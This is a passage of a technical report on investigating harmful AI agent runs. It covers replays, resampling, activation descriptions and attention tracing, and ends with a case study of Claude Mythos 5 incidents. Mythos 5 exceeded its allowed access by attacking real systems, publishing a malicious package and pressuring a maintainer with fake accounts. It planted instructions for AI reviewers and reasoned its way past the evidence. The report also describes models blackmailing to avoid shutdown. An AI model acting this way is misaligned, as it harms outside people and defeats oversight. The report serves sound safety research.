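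When a description leaves something out, that is also only weak evidence that the model wasn't representing it. In a test where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed the suspicion less often than the model's own text did. Even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. Results can also depend on which layer is examined. For a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded, descriptions from autoencoders at a middle layer referred to those flaws as a known phenomenon, while descriptions from a later layer mentioned only specific habits.

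Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer has less opportunity to make up a plausible story than a model questioned directly, since it receives one activation and not the whole transcript. Comparing the two methods would show whether the verbalizer adds anything to simply asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes such a comparison with Qwen3-8B, using traits such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers ask the model about the trait in 32 different wordings, giving it either the essay or only descriptions of a few activations.

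### Who can run these methods

All these methods need the model's weights, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. If the invoice agent ran on a closed model, the wholesaler would have to ask the developer to do the analysis. The developer might have an interest in the result, and it would choose which tokens and layers to examine and which findings to release. Anthropic has published code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can study the method, but they can't check Anthropic's readings of Claude.

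Companies that adapt an open model are in a better position. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested. Hardware can still be a limit. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30,000-token context, plain attention averaging used 74.8 GB of memory and AttnTrace used 39.9 GB.

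If a model is closed, investigators can run AttnTrace on an open model instead. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from six closed models, including GPT-5 and two Claude Haiku models. AttnTrace found 87 to 92% of the passages containing planted instructions, compared with 93% for Llama's own outputs. In another case, GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a favorable review. Using Llama, AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first.

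A planted instruction is easy for a stand-in to find because most models recognize it as an instruction. As with ablation, investigators can use the stand-in to make a shortlist of passages, then test the shortlist on the original model through its ordinary service. When Wang and colleagues removed the passages Llama had flagged and ran the closed models again, the success rate of the planted instructions fell from 38–82% to at most 3%.

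## Re-running the agent from earlier points

Investigators can return the agent to an earlier point in the run and let it continue many times to see what else it might have done, such as phoning the supplier first. Ablation usually measures how likely one recorded action was, so it doesn't show these alternatives. Re-running takes a lot of computation and a working copy of the agent's environment, but it is the most direct test of whether a harmful act depended on something in the context.

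### The procedure

Investigators choose a starting point and restore the exact context the model had there, with the same model version, tools and sampling settings. They let the agent continue, say, 50 times without changing anything. The share of these runs that end in the target action is the baseline rate. Investigators then change one thing, such as the wording of an email, and run another 50 continuations. The difference between the two shares is an estimate of the change's effect.

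Alternating runs between the two groups, or arms, is safer because a change in the provider's servers halfway through then affects both. Investigators should also define the target action before they see any results. A program can check each run for a payment, but other outcomes need a judge, who shouldn't know which arm a run came from. Shah prefers fixed rules to model judges for any result that people will rely on, because judges make their own errors. As with ablation, a third arm with a harmless edit is a useful control.

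The agent also needs tools that respond, but real tools could repeat the harm, so investigators need substitutes. They can replay the recorded tool outputs, but only while the agent makes the same calls as before. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows that the calls of an agent that navigates websites can change within one step. The researchers removed the agent's chosen action from its options and let it continue. At the next step, the edited and original runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared about half of their words.

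A restored copy of the email account, shared drive and payment system can return results for the agent's new tool calls. If no copy exists, a language model can generate plausible results, as a Claude model did in Anthropic's replays of real incidents. Investigators should leave what they are testing out of the simulating model's prompt, because the model might otherwise make the supplier easier to reach by phone in one arm of the experiment than in the other.

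Investigators also decide how far each run should go. If they stop after the agent's next action, they don't need to run or simulate any tools, but they miss cases where the agent first searches the drive and makes the payment three steps later. Longer runs catch these cases but depend more on simulated tool outputs.

### Finding the point of commitment

Re-running can also show when an act became hard to avoid, even if investigators change nothing. They restart the agent just before each step and count how often the harm recurs. In the invoice case, the results might look like this:

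| The agent restarts just before it | Payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Opens the email | 30 |
| Searches the shared drive | 37 |
| Reasons about the phone call | 41 |
| Calls the payment tool | 50 |

An early step can seem important merely because restarting from it also re-runs the later steps. When the agent restarts before it opens the email, it also reasons afresh about the phone call, and that later decision may be what prevents the payment in 20 of the 50 runs. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the reasoning about the phone call. Shah's tool found the right step in artificial examples with a known cause, but the paper reports no such test on real agent failures.

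The point of commitment is the agent's last real chance to avoid the harm. To find the text that led the agent there, investigators still have to edit the context.

### Scoring sentences in the reasoning

Researchers developed much of this method on chains of thought, which need no tools. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

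For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. The new sentence often says the same thing in other words, which reveals little about whether the original mattered. The researchers therefore counted only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

importance of a sentence = sum over all answers of q × ln(q / p)

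Here p is the fraction of runs with the sentence that give a particular answer, and q is the fraction of runs without the sentence that give the same answer. The sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If removing the sentence cut the rate of an action from 60% to 12%, the sentence's importance would be about 0.50.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, had ranked calculations highest, but it does not measure the influence of an early plan that makes a later calculation almost inevitable. An investigator who blames the payment call likewise overlooks the earlier plan that led to it.

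The researchers also compared resampling with two attention-based measures. Both correlated weakly with resampling, at about 0.2, so attention is a poor substitute for re-running when investigators want to know which sentence in the reasoning mattered.

### When a deleted idea comes back

A model may leave an idea out of a resampled sentence but return to it three sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea did not return. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience. They then measured a sentence's importance using only the runs in which its content never reappeared.

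They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Sentences in which the models declared that their own survival came first were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, even though they look like an obvious motive. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, that corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. Before the researchers removed the ideas that kept returning, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

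Macar and colleagues leave open the possibility that self-preservation played a part, since a model's internal motives may differ from what it writes. Their result is still a reason for investigators to be cautious about an incriminating sentence in a chain of thought, because the agent might have done the same thing without writing it.

### Natural replacements and handwritten edits

Investigators can test a sentence's effect by replacing it with one they write themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with a slower method, in which the model wrote many possible next sentences at the same point and the researchers picked those with the intended meaning, such as doubt about the plan. They call these replacements on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them there.

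Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in another context all changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. They often clashed with the surrounding reasoning, and the text that followed either did not reflect them or soon overrode them. Natural replacements had much larger effects and, for some types of sentence, eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail runs, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of natural ones.

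A handwritten edit can therefore make an important reasoning step look irrelevant to the harmful action. In the invoice case, investigators could instead repeatedly restart the agent just before it concludes that nobody needs to phone, keep the attempts in which it expresses doubt, and let it continue from there. If the agent reaches the same conclusion nearly every time, they may need hundreds of attempts to collect enough expressions of doubt.

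The email is different because the agent didn't write it. A replacement email only has to be one that a real supplier might have sent.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether outside information still affects a model's answer when the information is removed but the reasoning it shaped is kept. They chose 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers, then repeated this with one more sentence each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Investigators who delete the email but keep the reasoning it shaped may therefore underestimate its effect.

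### Re-running whole agents

Several systems from 2026 apply the method to complete agent runs. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) looks for the false statement that led an agent to a wrong answer. One model checks the claims in each step, another ranks the suspect steps and edits the transcript, and the original agent continues from the edited step.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with a corrected version, keeps the earlier steps and re-runs the later ones. It counts the step as responsible if the final result changes. A language model writes the corrections after seeing how the run failed, so they may contain knowledge that the agent didn't have. As with the repairs in ReplayRCA, a successful correction shows that changing the step could have prevented the failure, but it doesn't explain why the agent went wrong.

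When several agents work together, investigators can vary one agent's message. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that holds everything before one agent's decision constant, samples alternative messages or actions for that agent, and compares the results. Investigators with a working copy of the model could have run a similar test on the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

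### The invoice case with 50 runs per arm

Suppose the wholesaler's investigators restart the agent just before it opens the email. In the first arm, they change nothing. In the second, they replace the email's message with an ordinary note about the same invoice and remove the copied wording from the payment notes. They treat the message and its copy as one component because either alone might be enough to make the agent pay. The attached invoice shows the new account number in both arms. A run counts as a payment if the agent pays that account without having anyone phone the supplier.

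The agent pays in 30 of 50 runs (60%) with the email and 6 of 50 without it. The rate with the email is lower than the 90% in the ablation example because the agent now does its reading and reasoning again in each run, and sometimes decides to phone instead of paying.

difference = p₁ − p₀ = 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48

Chance affects both rates, so investigators should report a range:

95% interval = 0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50) = 0.32 to 0.64

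The email clearly made payment more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain with 50 runs per arm. The investigators would need 200 runs per arm to halve the width of the interval, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

This formula fails when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If all 50 runs end in payment, it gives a margin of zero, though the true rate could still be 95%. For single rates, Shah uses the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 93% to 100%. Fifty runs are also far too few to reliably detect rare acts. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's research task. At that rate, 50 continuations would show no falsification about 92% of the time.

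### The probability of necessity

The difference of 0.48 describes all runs from that point, including those in which the agent never pays. After a loss, people usually ask something narrower: given that the agent paid, how likely is it that it would not have paid without the email? This is the probability of necessity. Under two assumptions, it follows from the same rates:

probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

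Dividing 100 imagined runs by what the agent would do in each situation shows where this comes from:

| | Would pay without the email | Would not pay without the email |
|---|---|---|
| Pays with the email | 12 | 48 |
| Does not pay with the email | 0 | 40 |

The agent pays in 60 of these runs when the email is present, and the email was necessary for the payment in 48 of those 60. The 95% interval for this proportion, calculated from the ratio p₀ / p₁, is about 0.56 to 0.91. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard error of √(1/6 − 1/50 + 1/30 − 1/50) = 0.40. Even the lower end of the interval is above the 50% threshold that many civil courts use.

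One assumption is no confounding, meaning that nothing except the email differs between the arms in a way that affects payment. The investigators can largely ensure this because they control the edit. The original run must also resemble the baseline runs. If the provider has changed the model since the original run, the 0.80 describes the new model.

The formula also assumes that the email never prevents a payment, which is why the table contains a zero. This could be wrong if the email's urgent tone sometimes made the agent suspicious of an invoice it would otherwise have paid. Suppose that happened in 5 of the 100 runs. Of the 12 runs in which the agent would pay without the email, it would then pay with the email in only 7, so the email would have been necessary for 53 of the 60 payments, or 88%. If the assumption fails, then, 0.80 is too low.

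### What would have happened in this run

The probability of necessity treats the recorded run as a random member of all the runs that ended in payment, so it doesn't show what this particular run would have done without the email.

More re-runs can't settle that question. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain that two causal models can predict the same rates after every possible edit and still disagree about what would have happened in a single case. In the invoice case, if the agent's random draws with the email were independent of its draws without it, about 7 of the 60 runs in which it pays would also have ended in payment without the email. The probability of necessity would then be 0.88, compared with 0.80 using the figures in the table. Both values are consistent with payment rates of 60% with the email and 12% without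 it.

Researchers have tried to answer the question by holding the run's luck fixed. A model can choose its next token by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and taking the highest total:

next token = the token t with the largest value of log P(t) + U(t)

Investigators can sample each token by adding a random number U(t) to the log-probability of every candidate token t and choosing the token with the highest total. If each U(t) is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, this selects every token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is then in the numbers U, so investigators can edit the context and replay the run with the same numbers, which produces a Gumbel-max counterfactual.

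*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and picks it. If an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the replay must pick A again. This property, called stability, means that the model changes its choice only if another token's probability has risen relative to the original token's. For a single yes-or-no decision in the invoice case, stability gives a probability of necessity of 0.80, the same as the simple formula.

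The researchers tested the method on two open-weight models with eight billion parameters. They made two separate one-token changes to each of the models' answers to 2,000 questions, and had the models rewrite everything after the changed token. The new text was closer to the original when the models reused the random numbers from the original sampling than when they drew new ones. But a trivial change could still lead to very different text. When the captain in a short story was renamed from Lyra to Maeve, the opening stayed the same, but the story ended with a reunion of lovers instead of a lonely captain.

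The method needs the random numbers, or at least the state of the program that generated them. Chatzi and colleagues store that state for every token. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer which numbers could have produced the recorded text. Many sets of numbers fit, so their approach gives a range of possible outcomes. Both approaches need the model's probabilities for all tokens, so neither works with most commercial services.

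A more basic problem is that another sampling rule could give every token the same probability and still produce a different counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that Haugh and Singal have disputed whether stability is always a suitable assumption. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which rewrites student essays, has a setting that controls how closely the new text follows the old when the recovered numbers are reused. An investigator's choice of setting would therefore partly determine the result.

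Agents add a further difficulty, because the same output can mean different actions in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The researchers then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the random numbers from the first scene makes the agent more likely to choose "2" again, so a cautious agent looks reckless. The researchers' method first classifies the action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carries that meaning over to the new situation. It works with any model that returns text, but someone has to choose the categories.

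Investigators can support a statement such as "without the email, this agent pays in 12% of runs" with evidence. A statement about what this particular run would have done without the email also depends on a theory of how the run's randomness would have carried over, and investigators who make such a statement should name that theory.

### Replaying at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes chance from sampling, but the same prompt can still produce different answers, as it did in Thinking Machines' test. This happens because rounding depends on the order in which a server adds numbers. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. The order changes with the number of requests the server processes together (the batch size), so a replay at a busier or quieter time can differ from the original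 run.

Batch-invariant inference fixes this order, so a request gets the same result whatever else the server is doing. The company had to rewrite three kinds of operation, including attention, which now splits long inputs into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

This makes an exact replay possible if the original run also used such a system on the same hardware and software. Investigators can't apply it afterwards to recover a run from an ordinary server, because they don't know what else was in the batch. An exact replay gives the same result every time, so they still have to vary the random numbers to measure a baseline rate.

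Gruber and Hilgert likewise say that agents in general can leave different traces when given identical inputs, because the model, its surroundings and its changing context together determine which tools it uses. If a replay doesn't reproduce the harmful act, that alone is no reason to think someone forged the log.

### What can spoil a replay

The original model may no longer exist, as with the deactivated model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or it may have changed while keeping the same name. According to the software company Morph, providers update models and servers without notice, and the "system_fingerprint" field in the response can reveal some of these changes. Investigators should compare this field in the replay with the saved original. They can also give the model the recorded context at many ordinary steps and count how often it chooses the recorded action. Shah's tool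 reports this match rate. A low rate may mean only that the agent's choices vary a lot, but a drop between two dates suggests that something has changed.

A model may also react to the editing itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited models' earlier answers and reasoning, inserting text that argued for choices the models didn't normally make, such as blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized inserted text in 9 to 35% of cases and never mistook its own text for inserted text. It often returned to its usual choice without reporting that anything was wrong. An investigator who inserts a sentence and sees no effect might therefore conclude that such a sentence doesn't matter, when the model has only resisted the edit.

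Models rarely mention such edits on their own. Investigators could ask the model about them after each run. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told a Llama model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its response, then asked whether someone had. Investigators would also need to ask about unedited runs for comparison, because some models disown text they did write. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, disowned most of its own successful coding runs.

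Technical traces can also reveal to a model that it is in a replay. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software that reloaded old conversations added hidden tags to the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags changed how often models denied writing the text. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, so investigators should compare the raw text of their replay with the original, character by character, to confirm that only the intended edit differs.

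Edits can also be unrealistic in ways unrelated to detection. If the replacement email thanks the company for a payment that never happened, the agent may stop to investigate, and the payment rate will then fall because of the false detail rather than the removal of the original email. Using several replacement emails reduces the risk that the result depends on one odd phrase.

The last problem is that an agent that has already taken several harmful steps may continue because of those steps, even after investigators remove what started them. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came after it. As with ablation, deleting only the email would leave the invoice agent's own reasoning in place, so investigators should also restart the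 agent from a point before it first read the email. Runs restarted from there will differ more from the original and need more simulated tool outputs, but they let the agent form its plan without the email's influence.

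## How the methods compared in the Claude Mythos 5 investigations

In September and October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published investigations of real incidents involving Claude Mythos 5. They read the model's reasoning, questioned the model, and re-ran it with an edited context. Anthropic also examined the model's activations. The investigators used several methods on the same runs, so their results show where one method supports another and where relying on a single method would have led to a wrong conclusion.

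### The two incidents

Both incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret string. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the company's four incidents. In the most serious one, the instructions told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model found the connection, opened accounts and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that security company's live database.

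UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its test of July 25 to 28. The model turned to an unrelated open-source project only after permitted methods failed. It used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. Nobody accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The instructions for some exercises mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions.

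### How the explanation changed

On July 30, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In its chain of thought, Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now thinks the reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated.

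The July explanation claimed that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation and that it attacked because of this belief. Investigators can test the first claim by checking how the model interpreted the evidence it had. They have to change that evidence and see whether the model acts differently to test the second.

### How the model read the evidence

Anthropic showed each tool output from the package-upload run separately to fresh instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the run, the model's chain of thought clearly treated only three outputs (1%, according to Anthropic) as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

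In one of those three cases, the model noted that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet. One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The test shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, and that something in its context kept it from doing so during the run. Some of the difference may be due to the original instructions rather than bias. They said there was no internet access, so an agent that trusted them had some reason to doubt what it saw, whereas the fresh instances had not read them. Investigators could measure the effect of the instructions by showing them to the fresh instances along with each output.

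### What the model admitted when asked

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility changed a great deal over the run:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Just after it committed to uploading the package | About 88% |
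| Around action 250 | About 15% |
| After the first compaction, including when it published the package | Near zero |
| Just after the second compaction | About 40% |

The model therefore acknowledged the danger most often around the time it chose the plan. The abrupt changes at both compactions suggest that the summaries may have caused them. Investigators could test a summary as they would any other component, by editing it and asking the model again.

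When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. The share was also lower just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic calls neither effect large. The rise under the private framing could mean that the model held back its concerns when it expected people to read them. But the framing also changed the wording of the question, and Anthropic found that wording generally influenced the answers. Testing several rewordings that don't promise privacy would show how much the share changes with wording alone.

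When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model took this back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic argues that when answers contradict each other like this, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes. The model may also have no settled belief and work out a new answer each time.

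### Changing the evidence

To test whether the belief influenced the model's actions, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from two points in the package-upload run. At action 58, the model was exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added cues, such as certificate details, to the preceding tool output to make the environment look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue for five turns.

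At action 67, cues that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whichever cues it saw. At action 58, the rate of acting outside the exercise stayed between about 74% and 89%. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

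These results count against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, far more doubt about that should have led to fewer attacks.

The belief still had some effect, because certainty that the target was real stopped the original plan when strong suspicion had not. The researchers also tried adding a single line to the tool output stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading it, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

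Anthropic used reminders of the task's scope to test whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. Without a reminder, it never stopped. With one, it stopped in 90% of replays when it had no earlier turns of its own activity, 55% after one turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

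The model may instead have continued because it inferred from the edited transcript that the instruction didn't apply. It had written the turns that follow the reminder before the reminder was inserted, so the transcript makes it look as if it had already read the instruction and ignored it. Letting the model write new turns after the reminder would remove this problem.

### Internal signals

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down. One, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The other tool, natural language autoencoders, produces text descriptions of activations. Of 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment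 simulated, 44 (19%) had a description suggesting that it was real.

The first difference is small, and Anthropic reports no matched comparison for the second figure. Such descriptions often contain invented details, so some of the 44 may be errors.

The autoencoders also produced descriptions of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing in these answers, so a description such as "building a justification" may only describe the text. The company regards the internal evidence as inconclusive on its own. Without the questions and the edited replays, that evidence would not have justified dropping the July explanation.

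### Two models with different reasons

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. Its chain of thought recognized that the company was real. When Anthropic asked, it said so in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also said it was authorized to access the system. Edited replays showed that the assumption about permission was what mattered:

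| Added to the context | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | About 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The banner reduced the rate by 46 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version, which would give a margin of error of about 18 points, so the effect is clear despite the small sample. Realism cues made no difference because the model already treated the company as real.

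For Opus 4.7, the reasoning, the answers and the replays all point to the same cause. Its later admissions are weaker evidence. When Anthropic asked who had authorized it and whether that authorization covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. But the question was leading, and in replays the model's reasoning raised permission only 1.5% of the time.

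The third case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that this internet was a complete replica. It then attacked machines on a neighboring network. Eventually it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

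The model stopped in the logged run, but when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when the company name was fictional. The real name therefore seems to have been necessary for the model to stop, but it was rarely enough. Someone who read only the log would conclude that the model stopped once it understood what it was doing.

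The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance of it stopping within 100 actions would be about 43%. But Anthropic notes that the decisions may be closely related, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

Another experiment suggests that one cause was the lack of a way to end the task without penalty, which no search of the existing context could have found. When Anthropic added this option to the instructions, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Once it had started to consider whether the internet was real, however, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

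### AISI's replays

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked much the same questions about their own incident. They took the run up to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, compacted it into a summary, as the original test had done during long runs, and edited that summary. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool outputs or asked it about the maintainer.

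The original summary called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as simulated. The researchers corrected this wording in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still continued the attack. The misleading labels were not needed to keep the attack going, although they may have helped to start it.

The researchers next added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went on to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 runs.

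Adding a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number to 3 of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

Both investigations found that evidence about the target changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did, and that a direct instruction usually stopped it. In Anthropic's replays, one line stating that the host was real was enough to end the original plan, but AISI's clarifications included equally plain statements and had no visible effect. Two differences may explain this, though neither group tested them. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, while AISI's statements were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. AISI's model had also already taken action against the maintainer.

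The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question asked. When AISI asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes and attacked anyway. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

The researchers then examined the arguments behind the wrong answers, listed 15 types that they judged clearly invalid, and counted how often each model used them. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude's coding tool, but many human developers use such files. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for its errors. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the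 maintainer was simulated.

As the attack went on, the model called the maintainer simulated more often. An AI grader reviewed only the tool calls and their results. It judged that this evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in one. Anthropic had seen a similar decline in admissions before the second compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task, but they say this is difficult to analyze.

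Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic studied the most serious run in depth and examined the other eight. XenoSpectrum reports that the model repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight, and tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five. Because unsanctioned actions occurred in nine runs, the most serious run is hard to dismiss as an unlucky sample. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered that run about as serious as the package upload, but thought it departed somewhat less from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

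### How well supported the conclusions are

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 read the evidence in a way that favored continuing | Several methods, across both incidents: outputs judged in isolation, questions during the run, and AISI's count of invalid arguments |
| Cues that the target was real changed its words more than its actions | Edited replays of both incidents |
| A direct instruction about scope usually stopped it | Edited replays of both incidents |
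| Its own recent activity weakened such an instruction | One kind of edit, repeated on three of Anthropic's incidents |
| It had doubts that it did not write down | Weak internal signals, and the answers it gave to "private" questions |
| Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed it had permission | Reasoning, answers and edited replays |
| The research model's decision to stop was unusual | Replays from one point in one run |

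The two organizations ran separate analyses but shared and discussed their findings throughout, so their agreement is somewhat less independent than it looks. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Both also relied on AI graders. Claude Opus 5 classified all the outputs in AISI's experiments, although it was also one of the models under test. Anthropic's researchers designed their own graders and read flagged outputs, but they could not check everything. They have most confidence in comparisons between versions of an experiment, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both versions. They advise more caution about single rates. At action 67, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of five-turn replays in one experiment, and proceeded on the next turn about 77% of the time in another. The two experiments measured different things,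 so neither figure is a general baseline rate.

Another problem with simulated continuations is that a model is correct if it says it is in a simulation. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays for this reason. In 89% of runs in AISI's wider evaluation, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of the incident replays, so AISI thinks its main findings about Mythos 5 hold. Anthropic adds that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

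Despite what happened in July, Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about re-running and internal signals, which depend more on details of the setup. However, the edited replays were the better evidence of what caused the attack, because only they could show that the model's actions barely changed when it said something different about the simulation.

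The same reasoning had made Anthropic's monitors less likely to flag the actions. One monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the package-upload run when its input included the reasoning, and about 50% when its input included only the user messages, tool calls and results.

### Why newer models behaved better

Both organizations also built simulated exercises to see how other models would behave. Anthropic's scenario reproduces behavior from its own incidents and from AISI's.

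| | AISI's evaluation | Anthropic's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 scenarios, with 200 to 500 runs per model | 150 runs |
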